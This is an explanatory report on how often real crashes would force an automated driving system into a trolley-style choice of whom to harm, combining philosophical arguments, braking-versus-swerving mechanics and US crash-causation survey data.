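# How often real crashes present ethical dilemmas to a driving system

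## What would count as an ethical dilemma in a crash

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, without human supervision, under stated conditions. Robotaxis, which now carry passengers in several cities, are driverless taxis that use such systems. Any of these systems will sometimes crash, and philosophers and engineers have argued for more than a decade over whether they will also have to choose whom to harm. How often they face that choice is a factual question, but the answer depends heavily on which situations one counts.

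*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a standard example, in which an automated car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus suddenly veers into its lane. The car can steer left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash for its own occupants but avoids the bus. It can hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash for both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus returns to its lane in time, nobody gets hurt, but this is unlikely because the bus has drifted so far. Otherwise the two vehicles collide at the corners, which tends to injure people more than a full frontal impact does.

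The car dilemma is modelled on a case the philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver can carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, discusses this alongside Foot's second case, in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people accept the first killing and reject the second. Foot wanted to explain that difference, not to address traffic safety.

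Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, traces how the idea came to be applied to self-driving cars. Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen raised the question for driverless trains in 2009. The philosopher Patrick Lin applied it to cars from 2013, newspapers began covering it around 2015, and an online survey called the Moral Machine later presented such cases to millions of people. Some engineers have treated the dilemma as a design problem. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) proposes an onboard controller that would estimate in real time how badly each available collision would injure people, so that the car could steer into the least severe one.

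### Five conditions

In a trolley case, as Keeling defines it, the vehicle must take one of two actions, it knows what each will lead to, each spreads benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and no action satisfies them all. No crash record will ever contain a case like that, because nobody on a road knows the outcomes for certain. A definition that data can test has to give up the certainty and keep most of the rest. Call a situation a strict dilemma if it meets five conditions:

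1. The vehicle cannot avoid a collision, whatever it does with brakes, steering or accelerator.
2. At least two paths are physically open to it.
3. Those paths harm different people.
4. The system can tell all this in time to act on it.
5. No path is clearly better for everyone.

The bridge case only nearly meets the condition that a collision is unavoidable. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision state" for a state in which every possible future path of the machine ends in a collision. The bus might still swing back, so the car on the bridge is not quite in one. Anyone counting real cases would have to decide how small a chance of escape to ignore, and ignoring larger chances would make more cases count as dilemmas. The condition also excludes some choices that are plainly moral. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could either brake or save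 the pedestrians by accelerating into the rider. Braking would keep the car out of the crash, so this is not a strict dilemma.

Unlike many unavoidable crashes, the bridge scenario offers more than one path. Goodall gives the example of an automated car stopped at a red light, with queued vehicles on every side, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car cannot avoid the collision and has almost no control over how it is hit.

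Squeezing past the bus endangers the same people as hitting it head-on, so choosing between those two paths is an ordinary safety question. Going off the bridge is different because it hurts only the car's occupants, while the head-on crash also hurts people on the bus. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer case, in which a human driver swerves into the automated car's lane on a street with pedestrians and braking will not prevent a crash. The car can hit the vehicle that swerved, move across and risk hitting another oncoming vehicle, or mount the pavement and risk hitting a pedestrian. Each path endangers different people outside the car, and on two of the three paths those people did nothing to cause the danger.

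That leaves the question of whether any path on the bridge is clearly better. Goodall suggests that the car could score each path with a simple formula:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here *X* is the set of outcomes that could follow from one path, *P* is the probability of each outcome given that path, and *s* is a number for how bad the outcome is. The car would take the path with the lowest score. Suppose a severe injury counts twice as much as a moderate one. Squeezing past would score lower than the head-on crash only if the bus had more than a 50% chance of swinging back. By assumption that chance is low, so the car would not squeeze past.

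The remaining choice is between the head-on crash, which is better for the car's occupants, and going over the side, which is better for the bus passengers. On the same weighting, if everyone in both vehicles would suffer moderate harm in the head-on crash, going over the side scores better once the bus carries more people than the car. A bus far outweighs a car, though, so its passengers would probably be hurt less, and there would have to be more of them for going over the side to score better. The car would have a second or two to find out roughly how many people were on the bus. Goodall sets aside most such doubts by assuming near-perfect sensors, to show that ethical questions would remain even then. With real sensors, the textbook case barely qualifies as a dilemma, because a collision is only nearly certain and the conflict depends on a passenger count that the car may not have.

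### Where in the driving system a dilemma could arise

A rough picture of how these systems work helps explain the condition about telling in time. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of objects, such as a bus, a cyclist or a kerb. Prediction estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. Planning sets a path and a speed. Braking and steering then carry out the plan, within the limits of the tyres' grip. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, uses similar categories for human mistakes in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* They are sensing, predicting, planning and execution, plus incapacitation, for example by alcohol.

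A strict dilemma is a planning problem, and it can arise only after the system has detected other road users and correctly predicted their movements. A system has no choice to make about a pedestrian it never detects. If it detects her but wrongly predicts that she will stay on the kerb, it faces a choice only once she steps out, when fewer paths are open. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall puts the time needed to stop from 100 km/h at three seconds for a passenger car and eight for a loaded tractor-trailer, and argues that nobody can predict other road users' movements accurately over that time.

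The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the conditions for a dilemma tend to exclude one another. As Keeling summarizes the argument, a car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a trolley-style situation, and one moving fast enough to be in such a situation is unlikely to have enough control to decide. If Himmelreich is right, estimating how often each condition holds and multiplying the results would overstate how often dilemmas occur. His argument is theoretical, though, and applies least clearly to the moderate speeds common in city driving.

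### Risk trade-offs

The count changes greatly if the definition is loosened to include risk trade-offs, which are driving choices that lower one person's chance of harm and raise another's, usually with no crash following. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) gives the example of an automated car that comes up behind a cyclist. The car can stay behind, overtake within its own lane, or overtake in the opposite lane. Passing close puts the risk on the cyclist, while crossing the line shifts some of it to the car's passengers and anyone coming the other way.

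Goodall argues that any activity that moves risk from one person to another involves ethics. He uses this to answer the objection that crashes requiring ethical decisions are extremely unlikely. Driving always involves risk, he says, so by his definition an automated car makes ethical decisions on every trip.

Engineers who call dilemmas extremely rare and philosophers who call them routine can therefore both be right. The engineers usually mean something like the strict dilemma, and the philosophers usually mean risk trade-offs. The two questions need separate answers, because a fleet could drive for years without a strict dilemma and still pass every cyclist too closely.

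### Per mile, per crash, per fatal crash

Even with the definition fixed, "rare" can mean several things. Goodall collects US figures for 2009, when Americans drove about 2.95 trillion vehicle miles. Some 18.7 million vehicles were in crashes that year, or about one for every 160,000 miles driven, and 45,435 were in fatal crashes, or about one for every 65 million miles.

Now suppose that one in a hundred of the vehicles in fatal crashes faced a strict dilemma, and that no other vehicle did. (The figure is invented, and real dilemmas need not be fatal.) The same set of events then gives these rates:

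| Way of counting | Frequency of strict dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Per vehicle in a fatal crash | 1 in 100 |
| Per vehicle in any crash | about 1 in 41,000 |
| Per mile driven | 1 in 6.5 billion |
| US total for the year | about 450 |

People could quote the rate per mile to dismiss the problem, or the yearly total to press it. *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, a blog post from Freewheeling, makes a similar calculation for the whole world. With 12 trillion miles driven a year, one trolley case per 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 cases annually. The one-in-12-billion rate is also an assumption, so the calculation shows only that a tiny rate per mile is compatible with a large number of cases.

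Another weakness of the rate per crash is that it depends on what people report as a crash. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) gives a rate of 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo's test cars in California, against roughly 4.4 for US passenger cars in 2018. The gap is probably due partly to reporting, because companies testing in California must report minor damage that ordinary drivers often don't report to the police. Counting more minor crashes lowers the number of dilemmas per crash even if nothing changes on the road.

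### What crash evidence records and misses

Police records cover far more crashes than any other source. They typically give the type of collision, what each vehicle was doing, the place and the injuries. But an officer writes them after the crash, and they rarely show what other paths a driver could have taken. They also leave out crashes that drivers avoided, a limit that the German insurers' association (GDV) notes for accident databases in general in *Real World Effects of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026). This omission matters less for strict dilemmas, which end in a collision by definition, but it makes the records nearly useless for studying risk trade-offs.

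Naturalistic driving studies fill some of that gap. Researchers put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars and record them for months, which captures near-crashes, where a driver needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre and no contact occurred. Goodall describes a Virginia Tech study in which researchers could not use sensor data to distinguish some near-crashes from a "flying pass", where a driver approaches a stopped queue at speed and darts into a turning lane at the last moment, so they had to check video of the driver's face for signs of alarm. Such studies also record very few severe crashes. Scanlon (2021), a study of reconstructed crashes, cites estimates that it would take over 10 billion miles of driving to show statistically whether automated driving prevents fatal collisions, and no study with volunteers' cars comes near that.

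Crash reconstruction provides the most detail about individual crashes. Investigators work out paths, speeds and timing from physical evidence, recorded data and interviews. In the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), the interviews cover how those involved moved during the five seconds before the first impact, according to Johannsen. Researchers can use this detail to check whether there was an escape path, meaning a path that the vehicle could physically follow and that avoids the collision. They can also replay the crash with a driving system in place of the driver. But reconstruction is slow, so the samples are small, and what a driver saw or intended remains partly guesswork. Johannsen adds that GIDAS lacked information on how driver assistance systems had performed, and expected this gap to matter even more for self-driving vehicles.

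Reports of robotaxi crashes at least concern driving systems rather than human drivers. California has collected them since 2014, and a federal order has required them across the United States since 2021. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026) use such reports to classify technical failures and find that errors of perception and classification are the main type. The California forms record the manner of collision, the vehicles' movements and the location. These details can rule out many dilemmas, but confirming one would require a list of the paths that the planning software considered and rejected, which the forms do not include.

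No study appears to have counted strict dilemmas. The closest is probably *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*, which searches German crash cases for factors that researchers expect to make traffic more dangerous for automated driving. Counting those factors is very different from counting forced choices between victims. Other sources offer opinions. Robinson and colleagues call such situations "rare but not impossible", and Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* expresses the hope that they will be "remarkably rare".

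The frequency therefore has to be estimated by setting upper and lower limits. A strict dilemma must meet all five conditions, so evidence on any one of them can set an upper limit. For example, a car hit by a truck while standing in a queue had no second path, so that crash can be ruled out even if nothing else is known about it. A lower limit is harder to set because it requires at least one real crash documented in enough detail to show that it met all five conditions. Any upper limit drawn from human crashes applies only roughly to automated driving, because a driving system will avoid some crashes that people have and get into others that people would not.

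## The engineers' answer that the car should brake

In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer on the self-driving car project at Alphabet's X division, argued that people should stop worrying about trolley cases. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes him as saying that the project's cars had driven millions of miles without ever having to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother". He said that if a car did have to pick, it would usually mean the engineers had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, and that even then "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

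The first two claims are about how often dilemmas happen, and the third is about what a car should do in one. Someone could accept the advice to brake and still think dilemmas are common.

Chatham's record of miles is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose his cars had driven two million miles. If an event has not happened in that distance, statisticians usually put its highest plausible rate at about three divided by the number of miles, which here is one dilemma per 670,000 miles. By Goodall's figures, one US vehicle was in a crash for every 160,000 miles driven in 2009. So the cars could have encountered no dilemma even if nearly a quarter of crashes involved one.

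Brad Templeton, who writes and lectures on self-driving cars, defended a similar position in an October 2016 blog post, *Yikes*. He expects that no company will program a car to hit somebody by leaving its right of way, the part of the road where the law entitles it to be. Doing so would be illegal, and killing a person on the pavement could ruin the company no matter how many others the car saved. Developers also have little reason to test their cars on pavements or in oncoming traffic, so the cars would drive badly there. Templeton does think it makes sense for a car to swerve into an empty lane.

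The engineers' answer is a prediction about how cars will be designed. That design would stop a car from acting on many of the choices in the textbook cases, but it would not make the situations any rarer. The car could still physically swerve onto the pavement, and a company that programs it not to has decided in advance who gets hit.

Templeton had never read of a death or serious injury in which the driver could not avoid a crash but could choose whom to hit, and he suspected that such cases were hundreds of billions of miles apart. At the 2009 level of driving, that would be between three and fifteen a year in the United States. He argues that a driver who deliberately ran down one person to save another would make the news. That is probably true of deliberate choices, but a driver with half a second to react may never realise that there was a second path, and the police report is unlikely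 to mention it. Templeton calls for research to measure how often these cases occur.

### Davnall's case for braking in a straight line

Chatham gave two reasons for braking. The system's perception is more certain for what is directly in front of the car, and its control is more precise when braking than when swerving. The philosopher Rebecca Davnall developed both reasons into a full argument in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019). She reduces the scenarios in the literature to a common form, in which a properly serviced car detects an imminent collision and can either brake in a straight line or swerve while braking. Either way, it will hit something that is not a vehicle. She concludes that the car should always brake in a straight line, whoever is in its path.

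The argument begins with tyre grip. The part of a rolling tyre that touches the road is momentarily still relative to the road, so it grips by static friction, which is stronger than the kinetic friction of a sliding tyre. Static friction has a maximum, which Davnall compares to a budget shared by braking and turning. If the two together require more friction than this maximum, the tyre starts to slide and loses grip.

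A car that cannot stop in time must swerve sharply to miss what is ahead, which uses much of its tyres' grip. If it also brakes hard, it may skid, but if it brakes more gently, it hits whatever is in the new path at a higher speed. A skidding car is harder for other people to predict, and it may spin and hit something side-on, away from the crumple zone at the front. Davnall cites figures that put a driver's risk of death at 30 mph at 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact. At 40 mph the risks are 17% and 85%. For pedestrians, she cites a study in which the risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice that at 40 km/h and more than five times that at 30 km/h.

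Davnall argues that because swerving is riskier in itself, only a large difference between the people in the two paths could justify it, and the car would have to detect that difference. In one scenario she discusses, three drunken pedestrians stumble into the road and the car could swerve into a wall, endangering its passengers, a mother and child. No sensor can reliably detect that a pedestrian is drunk. Even counting people is hard, since those in front hide those behind. Age and frailty affect who survives, and clothing can hide both. People also move, so if a group of children runs into the road, some may jump back towards the pavement just as the car swerves that way. The car would also need data on the height of the kerb, any ditch hidden by the verge, and whether the grip is the same all the way across.

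Databases could supply some of this information, but a car could not look up strangers in the last second before a crash. It would have to constantly collect details about everyone nearby, which Davnall regards as a massive breach of privacy. She adds that designers choose one rule for all cars of a model before any crash happens. A single case in which swerving would have turned out well is therefore a poor reason to allow swerving in general.

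Better sensors and maps could weaken the part of this argument about information, but the part about grip will hold for as long as cars have rubber tyres.

Davnall says that because braking is always the better choice, the car will not really face a dilemma. That does not follow under this report's definition of a strict dilemma, which requires that no path be clearly better for everyone. Braking may be the least risky choice overall and still be worse than swerving for the person straight ahead. Designers can use her argument to decide what the car should do in such a case, but it still counts as a strict dilemma unless a swerve would probably have gone badly for that person too, for instance because the car would have skidded into them.

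Davnall acknowledges limits to her argument, mainly that it covers only cases with a single vehicle. If a heavy truck comes head-on into the car's lane, braking to a halt does little to reduce the impact, and it may be safer to mount a low kerb and stop there. She still thinks braking is unlikely to make things worse, because a slower car can turn more sharply and the truck driver gains time to correct, but she offers braking in such cases only as a policy worth considering. Goodall's car on the bridge also faces a second vehicle, an oncoming bus, so Davnall's main argument does not settle the best-known example in the field.

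A vehicle behind can also make hard braking dangerous. Davnall imagines a tarpaulin that blows into the road while a truck follows too closely. Braking hard to avoid a harmless collision could cause a serious one. The car would do better to brake gently and hit the tarpaulin, but then designers must let it judge which objects are safe to hit. Bends worry her less because a car should already be going slowly on a tight bend, so it has some grip left to steer with while it brakes.

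### Stopping distance and swerving distance

Simple mechanics shows how far the argument about grip depends on speed. Take a car on a dry, level road with a person standing still in its path. Let the friction coefficient μ be 0.8, so that the tyres can push the car in any direction with a force of up to 0.8 times its weight. Lowe and Guvenç (2021), in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches*, give a range of 0.8 to 1 for dry surfaces. Assume that the car responds instantly, that it must move *w* = 2 m sideways to miss the person, and that it uses all its grip either to brake or to steer. With *v* for speed and *g* for gravitational acceleration, the distance it needs to stop is

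$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

If it steers instead, it accelerates sideways at μ*g* and covers the 2 m in a time of √(2*w*/μ*g*), or about 0.7 seconds. Meanwhile it keeps moving forward at speed *v*, so the distance it needs is

$$d_{\text{swerve}} = v\sqrt{\frac{2w}{\mu g}}$$

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve 2 m | Range in which only a swerve misses |
|---|---|---|---|
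| 30 km/h | 4.4 m | 5.9 m | none |
| 50 km/h | 12.3 m | 9.9 m | 2.4 m |
| 70 km/h | 24 m | 14 m | 10 m |
| 100 km/h | 49 m | 20 m | 29 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve clear grows only in proportion to speed. The two are equal at about 40 km/h. Below that speed, a car that is too close to stop is also too close to swerve clear, so it has no real choice of whom to hit.

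At 50 km/h, the car has a choice between braking and swerving only if the person appears between 9.9 and 12.3 m ahead, a stretch it covers in less than a fifth of a second. If the person appears 10 m ahead, full braking slows the car to about 22 km/h before it hits them. Swerving without braking misses that person but hits anyone in the new path at 50 km/h. On the pedestrian figures that Davnall cites, someone hit at 50 km/h is more than five times as likely to die as someone hit at 22 km/h. Swerving into one bystander would therefore save lives on average only if more than five people were ahead of the car.

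At 100 km/h the argument for braking is much weaker. If the person is 30 m ahead, full braking still ends in a collision at about 62 km/h, which may well be fatal. Moving 2 m sideways in that distance takes less than half the available grip. If the next lane is empty, the car should clearly steer, and Davnall's warnings about loss of control matter less.

Some of the assumptions behind these figures favour swerving. At 50 km/h the car is moving sideways at about 20 km/h when it draws level with the person. It must then steer back, which carries it another 2 m across, for a total of 4 m, more than the width of most lanes. If it has only 2 m to spare and must finish the manoeuvre pointing straight ahead, it needs 14 m, which is more than it needs to stop. Under those conditions, swerving takes less distance than braking only above about 57 km/h.

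Other assumptions bias the comparison towards braking. A person near the edge of the car's path might need only half a metre of clearance. At 50 km/h the car can move that far sideways in 5 m, whereas if it braked in a straight line from 5 m away, it would hit the person at about 38 km/h. Always braking this way would be a bad rule here. But a shift of half a metre often keeps the car in its own lane and endangers nobody else, so these cases add few dilemmas.

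The car can also brake and steer together. Davnall describes the sum of the two forces as limited by the available grip, which is stricter than the usual engineering model. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) requires the combined force on a tyre to stay inside a "friction ellipse". If the ellipse is a circle, the forces combine like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, so a car can use 71% of its grip for braking and 71% for steering at the same time. Starting at 50 km/h, such a car moves 2 m sideways in about 9.8 m and slows to roughly 37 km/h by then. Anyone in the new path is still worse off than the person ahead would be under full braking, but by less than if the car only steered.

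A delay in responding adds the same distance to braking and swerving, so it does not change the range of distances at which a car can swerve but not stop. Slippery roads widen that range. Lowe and Guvenç give a friction coefficient of 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. At 0.25, a car at 50 km/h needs 39 m to stop and 18 m to swerve, so the range grows from 2.4 m to more than 20 m. Hard braking may also be dangerous on such a surface. The Freewheeling post describes a driver on an icy country road who ran over a rabbit rather than risk a skid. Companies can avoid part of this problem by keeping their cars off the road in such weather.

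The table gives a rough idea of frequency if we assume that people step out equally often at every distance. At 50 km/h, about a fifth of the people a car could not stop for would appear at a distance where it could still swerve around them. At 100 km/h, about 60% would. Nobody has shown that people step out this evenly, and a dilemma also requires someone to be in the path of the swerve. But if they did, dilemmas would make up a larger share of unavoidable collisions on fast roads than in cities, even though most pedestrians are in cities.

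The same formula can test Chatham's claim that a dilemma usually means an earlier mistake. Suppose a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van 5 m ahead. To be sure of stopping, a car that responds instantly must drive at no more than about 32 km/h, and one that takes half a second to respond must stay below about 21 km/h. Few people would call it a mistake to pass a parked van at 30 km/h. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has a similar view to Chatham's. In the Robohub article, he recommends driving carefully enough that dilemmas do not arise or can be made less severe by stopping quickly. This can work, but it requires slower driving wherever something blocks the view. It helps less when the danger comes from another driver, as with the bus on the bridge.

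### Cars that already steer out of trouble

Besides braking, carmakers have offered emergency steering on some models since 2017, at first in versions that the driver had to initiate. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues, 2022) describes an automatic version for cases such as a pedestrian who appears from behind a stationary object, too close for the car to stop. The software calculates a set of paths that the car could physically follow, discards those that leave the drivable space or lead to a collision, and ranks the rest. It triggers the swerve at the last moment when it would still work. The system does not compare victims, and if every path is discarded, it does not swerve.

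*Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen et al., 2023) simulates a motorway emergency that fits the pattern in the table. A car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when the vehicle ahead brakes hard. The gap is 26 m, but the car would need 42.3 m to brake safely, so the software steers around the other vehicle and avoids the crash. Steering is the right decision if there is free space alongside. If another vehicle is there, the emergency might become a dilemma that Davnall's argument does not cover.

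Tests at low speed favour braking. *Dodging the Moose* (2026) reports swerves by a real automated vehicle around a stationary obstacle at 7 m/s (about 25 km/h). In the extreme cases, the steering limits did not allow a safe swerve at that speed, so the planning software had to speed the vehicle up. In the hardest case, one planner found no way round the obstacle, and another found one only close to the steering limit. By the formula above, a car on dry asphalt could stop from 25 km/h in about 3 m.

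### A moral argument for staying in lane

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches nearly the same rule as Davnall without relying on tyre grip. He imagines seven adults waiting to cross a road. One judges the gap correctly and runs clear of the car's lane. Five follow too late and are still in that lane when the car arrives. The seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve across the road into the first runner, or swerve onto the pavement into the person who waited.

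Lawlor expects most people to reject swerving onto the pavement at once. If the only aim were to reduce deaths, hitting a person there would be no worse than hitting the first runner. He concludes that some places should stay safe even in an emergency. Pavements, crossings and traffic islands are the clearest examples, but he extends the idea to anyone who isn't in the wrong place. That includes the first runner, who had got out of the way. If cars swerved to save the larger number, the five who misjudged the gap would in effect get her killed. So the car should brake and stay in its lane, and swerve only when it can do so without putting others at risk.

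Lawlor stipulates that the car can swerve, so his argument applies just as well at 100 km/h, where Davnall's is weak. But accepting it means accepting five deaths in place of one, and he reports that many of his students preferred to swerve into the first runner. His argument also concerns only what the car should do, so it doesn't depend on how often such cases happen.

### Keeling and Himmelreich on whether rarity matters

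Keeling formalizes the claim that dilemmas are too rare to matter, calling it the "Not Going to Happen" argument. The first premise is that trolley cases are relevant to dilemmas in which someone must be harmed and the car must choose how to distribute the harm. The second is that automated cars will not encounter such dilemmas. The conclusion is that trolley cases are irrelevant to deciding which values a car's software should reflect.

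The usual reply denies the second premise by describing a hypothetical case, such as the bus on the bridge, but this shows only that dilemmas are possible. *Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* assumes that automated driving will produce them and calls this the dominant view in the debate, but philosophers can widely hold a view without anyone having counted crashes. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a software component that learns from human judgements how to act in a collision. It treats every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem, which the distances above make hard to believe. At the speeds at which cars cross many city junctions, a car that cannot stop in time usually cannot swerve clear either.

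Himmelreich's argument about speed and control supports the second premise, since it implies that a car facing an unavoidable collision will rarely be able to choose the outcome. He adds that if a system failure made the collision unavoidable, it may well have removed the car's ability to choose too. He claims only that unavoidability and control may conflict, because whether they do depends on engineering facts that he does not try to settle.

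The table suggests that this argument is stronger at moderate city speeds than at high speeds. At 50 km/h there is hardly any distance at which a car can no longer stop but can still swerve clear, so the two conditions nearly exclude each other. At 100 km/h they can both hold over a range of 29 m. A car travelling at that speed with a person 30 m ahead cannot stop, but it can steer and has about a second to do so.

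Himmelreich's argument works better for choices between a pedestrian and the car's own passenger. At low speed, a passenger protected by seat belts and airbags may only be injured if the car hits a wall, while the pedestrian could die if the car hits them, so the harms are unequal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger as well, the car may have little control left. The argument does not help with a choice between two pedestrians, who are equally exposed at any speed.

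Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, Himmelreich's claim that automated cars will never meet trolley cases, but replies that this does not make the cases irrelevant. That conclusion also requires the premise that a type of case is relevant only if cars will actually meet it, which he thinks is false. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still describes many real gases well. Similarly, a trolley case can isolate one feature of an action, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die, and show that it matters morally. If it matters there, it probably matters in more complicated crashes too.

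The comparison is only partly convincing. Physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the ideal gas law, so they know when to stop using it. Nobody has a similar test for moral judgements about trolley cases, and Keeling himself speaks only of a "not unreasonable hope" that they carry over. But he is right that showing dilemmas are rare does not show that thinking about them is useless. His reply defends the relevance of dilemmas and gives no reason to change the engineers' estimate of how often they occur.

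There is also less disagreement about what the car should do than the debate suggests. Keeling accepts that a car cannot follow rules that require it to know how many people each path would harm and how likely each of them is to survive, which is much the same as Davnall's point about missing information. He wants designers to use trolley cases to work out what matters, and does not expect the car to solve one on the road. A designer could agree with all of this and still program the car to brake, and Lawlor uses trolley cases to argue for roughly that rule. Braking is a much weaker answer in ordinary traffic, where a car spreads risk among other road users even when no crash is near. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that "hitting the brakes" cannot settle how the car should spread that risk.

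## What national crash records show

The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) is probably the fullest national evidence on how American crashes begin, though its data are almost twenty years old. Between 2005 and 2007, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent researchers to crash scenes before anyone had cleared them. The researchers listened to police and ambulance radio to find crashes, then interviewed drivers, passengers and witnesses while memories were fresh. They compared these accounts with the physical evidence and, where they could, downloaded data from the cars' event recorders.

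The main sample has 5,471 crashes. NHTSA weighted each one based on its chance of being selected, and together they represent about 2.19 million crashes over two and a half years. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, someone had called an ambulance, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing.

The towing rule leaves out many crashes with pedestrians, because a car that hits a pedestrian can often still be driven. *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008), a book of tables from the same project, lists only 27 entries in the file on non-motorists, out of 6,949 investigated crashes. Yet pedestrians were 18% of the people killed on US roads in 2023, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*. The survey is therefore good evidence about collisions between vehicles and about cars that leave the road, but nearly useless for studying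 the textbook choice between two groups of pedestrians.

For each crash, the researchers identified a "critical event", which put a vehicle on a course where a reasonably skilled driver could no longer avoid a collision, and a "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event. Every crash in the survey therefore meets the first condition for a strict dilemma, an unavoidable collision, from the critical event onwards, at least for a human driver. But the researchers coded what led to the critical event, whereas a dilemma would arise in the second or two after it, and none of the tables in NHTSA's report shows which paths were still open by then.

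The tables can still put an upper limit on how common particular kinds of dilemma are. In Goodall's bridge scenario, for example, a bus veers into the path of an oncoming car. Only 5.5% of the crashes involved vehicles travelling in opposite directions on the same road, and in most of those the driver presumably had no bridge to drive off and nobody else to hit.

### Brake failure

Foot's trolley has lost its brakes, and writers who apply the case to cars often keep that detail, since a car with working brakes has an obvious thing to do. The survey can test how often this happens. Researchers gave failed or degraded brakes as the critical reason in 39 of the sampled crashes. With the weights applied, the share is

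$$\frac{11{,}144}{2{,}189{,}166} \approx 0.5\%$$

or about one crash in 200.

The figure is imprecise because it rests on only 39 cases. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) revises the estimate to about 10,000 crashes. Brakes account for 22% of the 44,000 crashes with a vehicle-related reason, plus or minus 15.4 percentage points. If the 44,000 is treated as exact, brakes could account for 0.13% to 0.75% of all crashes. Uneven weights add to the imprecision. In Singh's tables, one of the 24 sampling areas supplies 3.8% of the recorded vehicle damage before weighting and 21.6% after.

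The researchers also judged vehicles mainly from the outside, so they may have missed faults. They could record a brake problem as an "associated factor" without making it the critical reason. They recorded one as either an associated factor or the critical reason for an estimated 25,233 vehicles. Even if each vehicle was in a different crash, that is only 1.2% of crashes. On the other hand, "degraded" brakes may still slow a car, so complete brake failure must be rarer than 0.5%.

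Brake failure doesn't necessarily create a dilemma either. Many drivers whose brakes fail probably just hit the vehicle in front. If one in ten could choose between paths that would hurt different people, which is a generous assumption, such dilemmas would arise in one crash in 2,000.

These figures make brake failure, the usual premise of trolley cases, look far-fetched, but they don't limit how common strict dilemmas are in general. A strict dilemma requires only that braking comes too late, which often happens even when the brakes work.

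### What the 94% figure means

In the survey's best-known result, researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and they could not determine it in the remaining 2%. The critical reason is usually the last failure in a chain, and NHTSA expressly rejects the common reading of the 94% as the share of crashes that human error causes. Researchers normally picked only one critical reason per crash, and NHTSA concedes that the choice can be subjective.

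Two crashes on wet roads show how much that choice matters. In one, a woman in a pickup truck accelerated to pass a minivan in the rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had less than a millimetre of tread. Researchers gave the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions, a driver error, and listed the tyres as an associated factor. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) describes the other crash, in which a car going downhill at about the speed limit slid on standing water, crossed the opposite lane and hit a utility pole. Its rear tyres had no tread at all. This time researchers made the tyres the critical reason and listed speed as an associated factor. Both crashes involved speed, worn tyres and a wet road, but only the first counts towards the 94%.

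The coding also concentrates on one vehicle per crash. In another of NHTSA's examples, a driver dazzled by headlights turned left at a junction across the path of an oncoming car. She was the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action starts a conflict, and the researchers assigned her the critical reason. The oncoming driver was the responder, the road user who has to react. The researchers recorded his assumption that she would stop only as an associated factor. If either driver had faced a choice about whom to hit, it would more likely have been the responder, but the headline figures don't cover responders.

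One driver's error can force a dilemma on another. It can also force one on the same driver two seconds later, which was roughly Chatham's point about earlier mistakes. So even if drivers' errors explain 94% of crashes, dilemmas are not necessarily confined to the other 6%.

### Which errors driving systems would have to avoid

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) went back to the survey's case files to ask which crashes automated driving would prevent. Unlike the critical reason, its analysis lets one crash have several contributing factors, sorted into its five categories of human error. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (by Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby) gives these shares:

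| Type of crash | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|
| Only sensing errors | 23% |
| Incapacitated driver | 10% |
| All others, which could remain | 67% |
| Of these, with a planning error | 41% |
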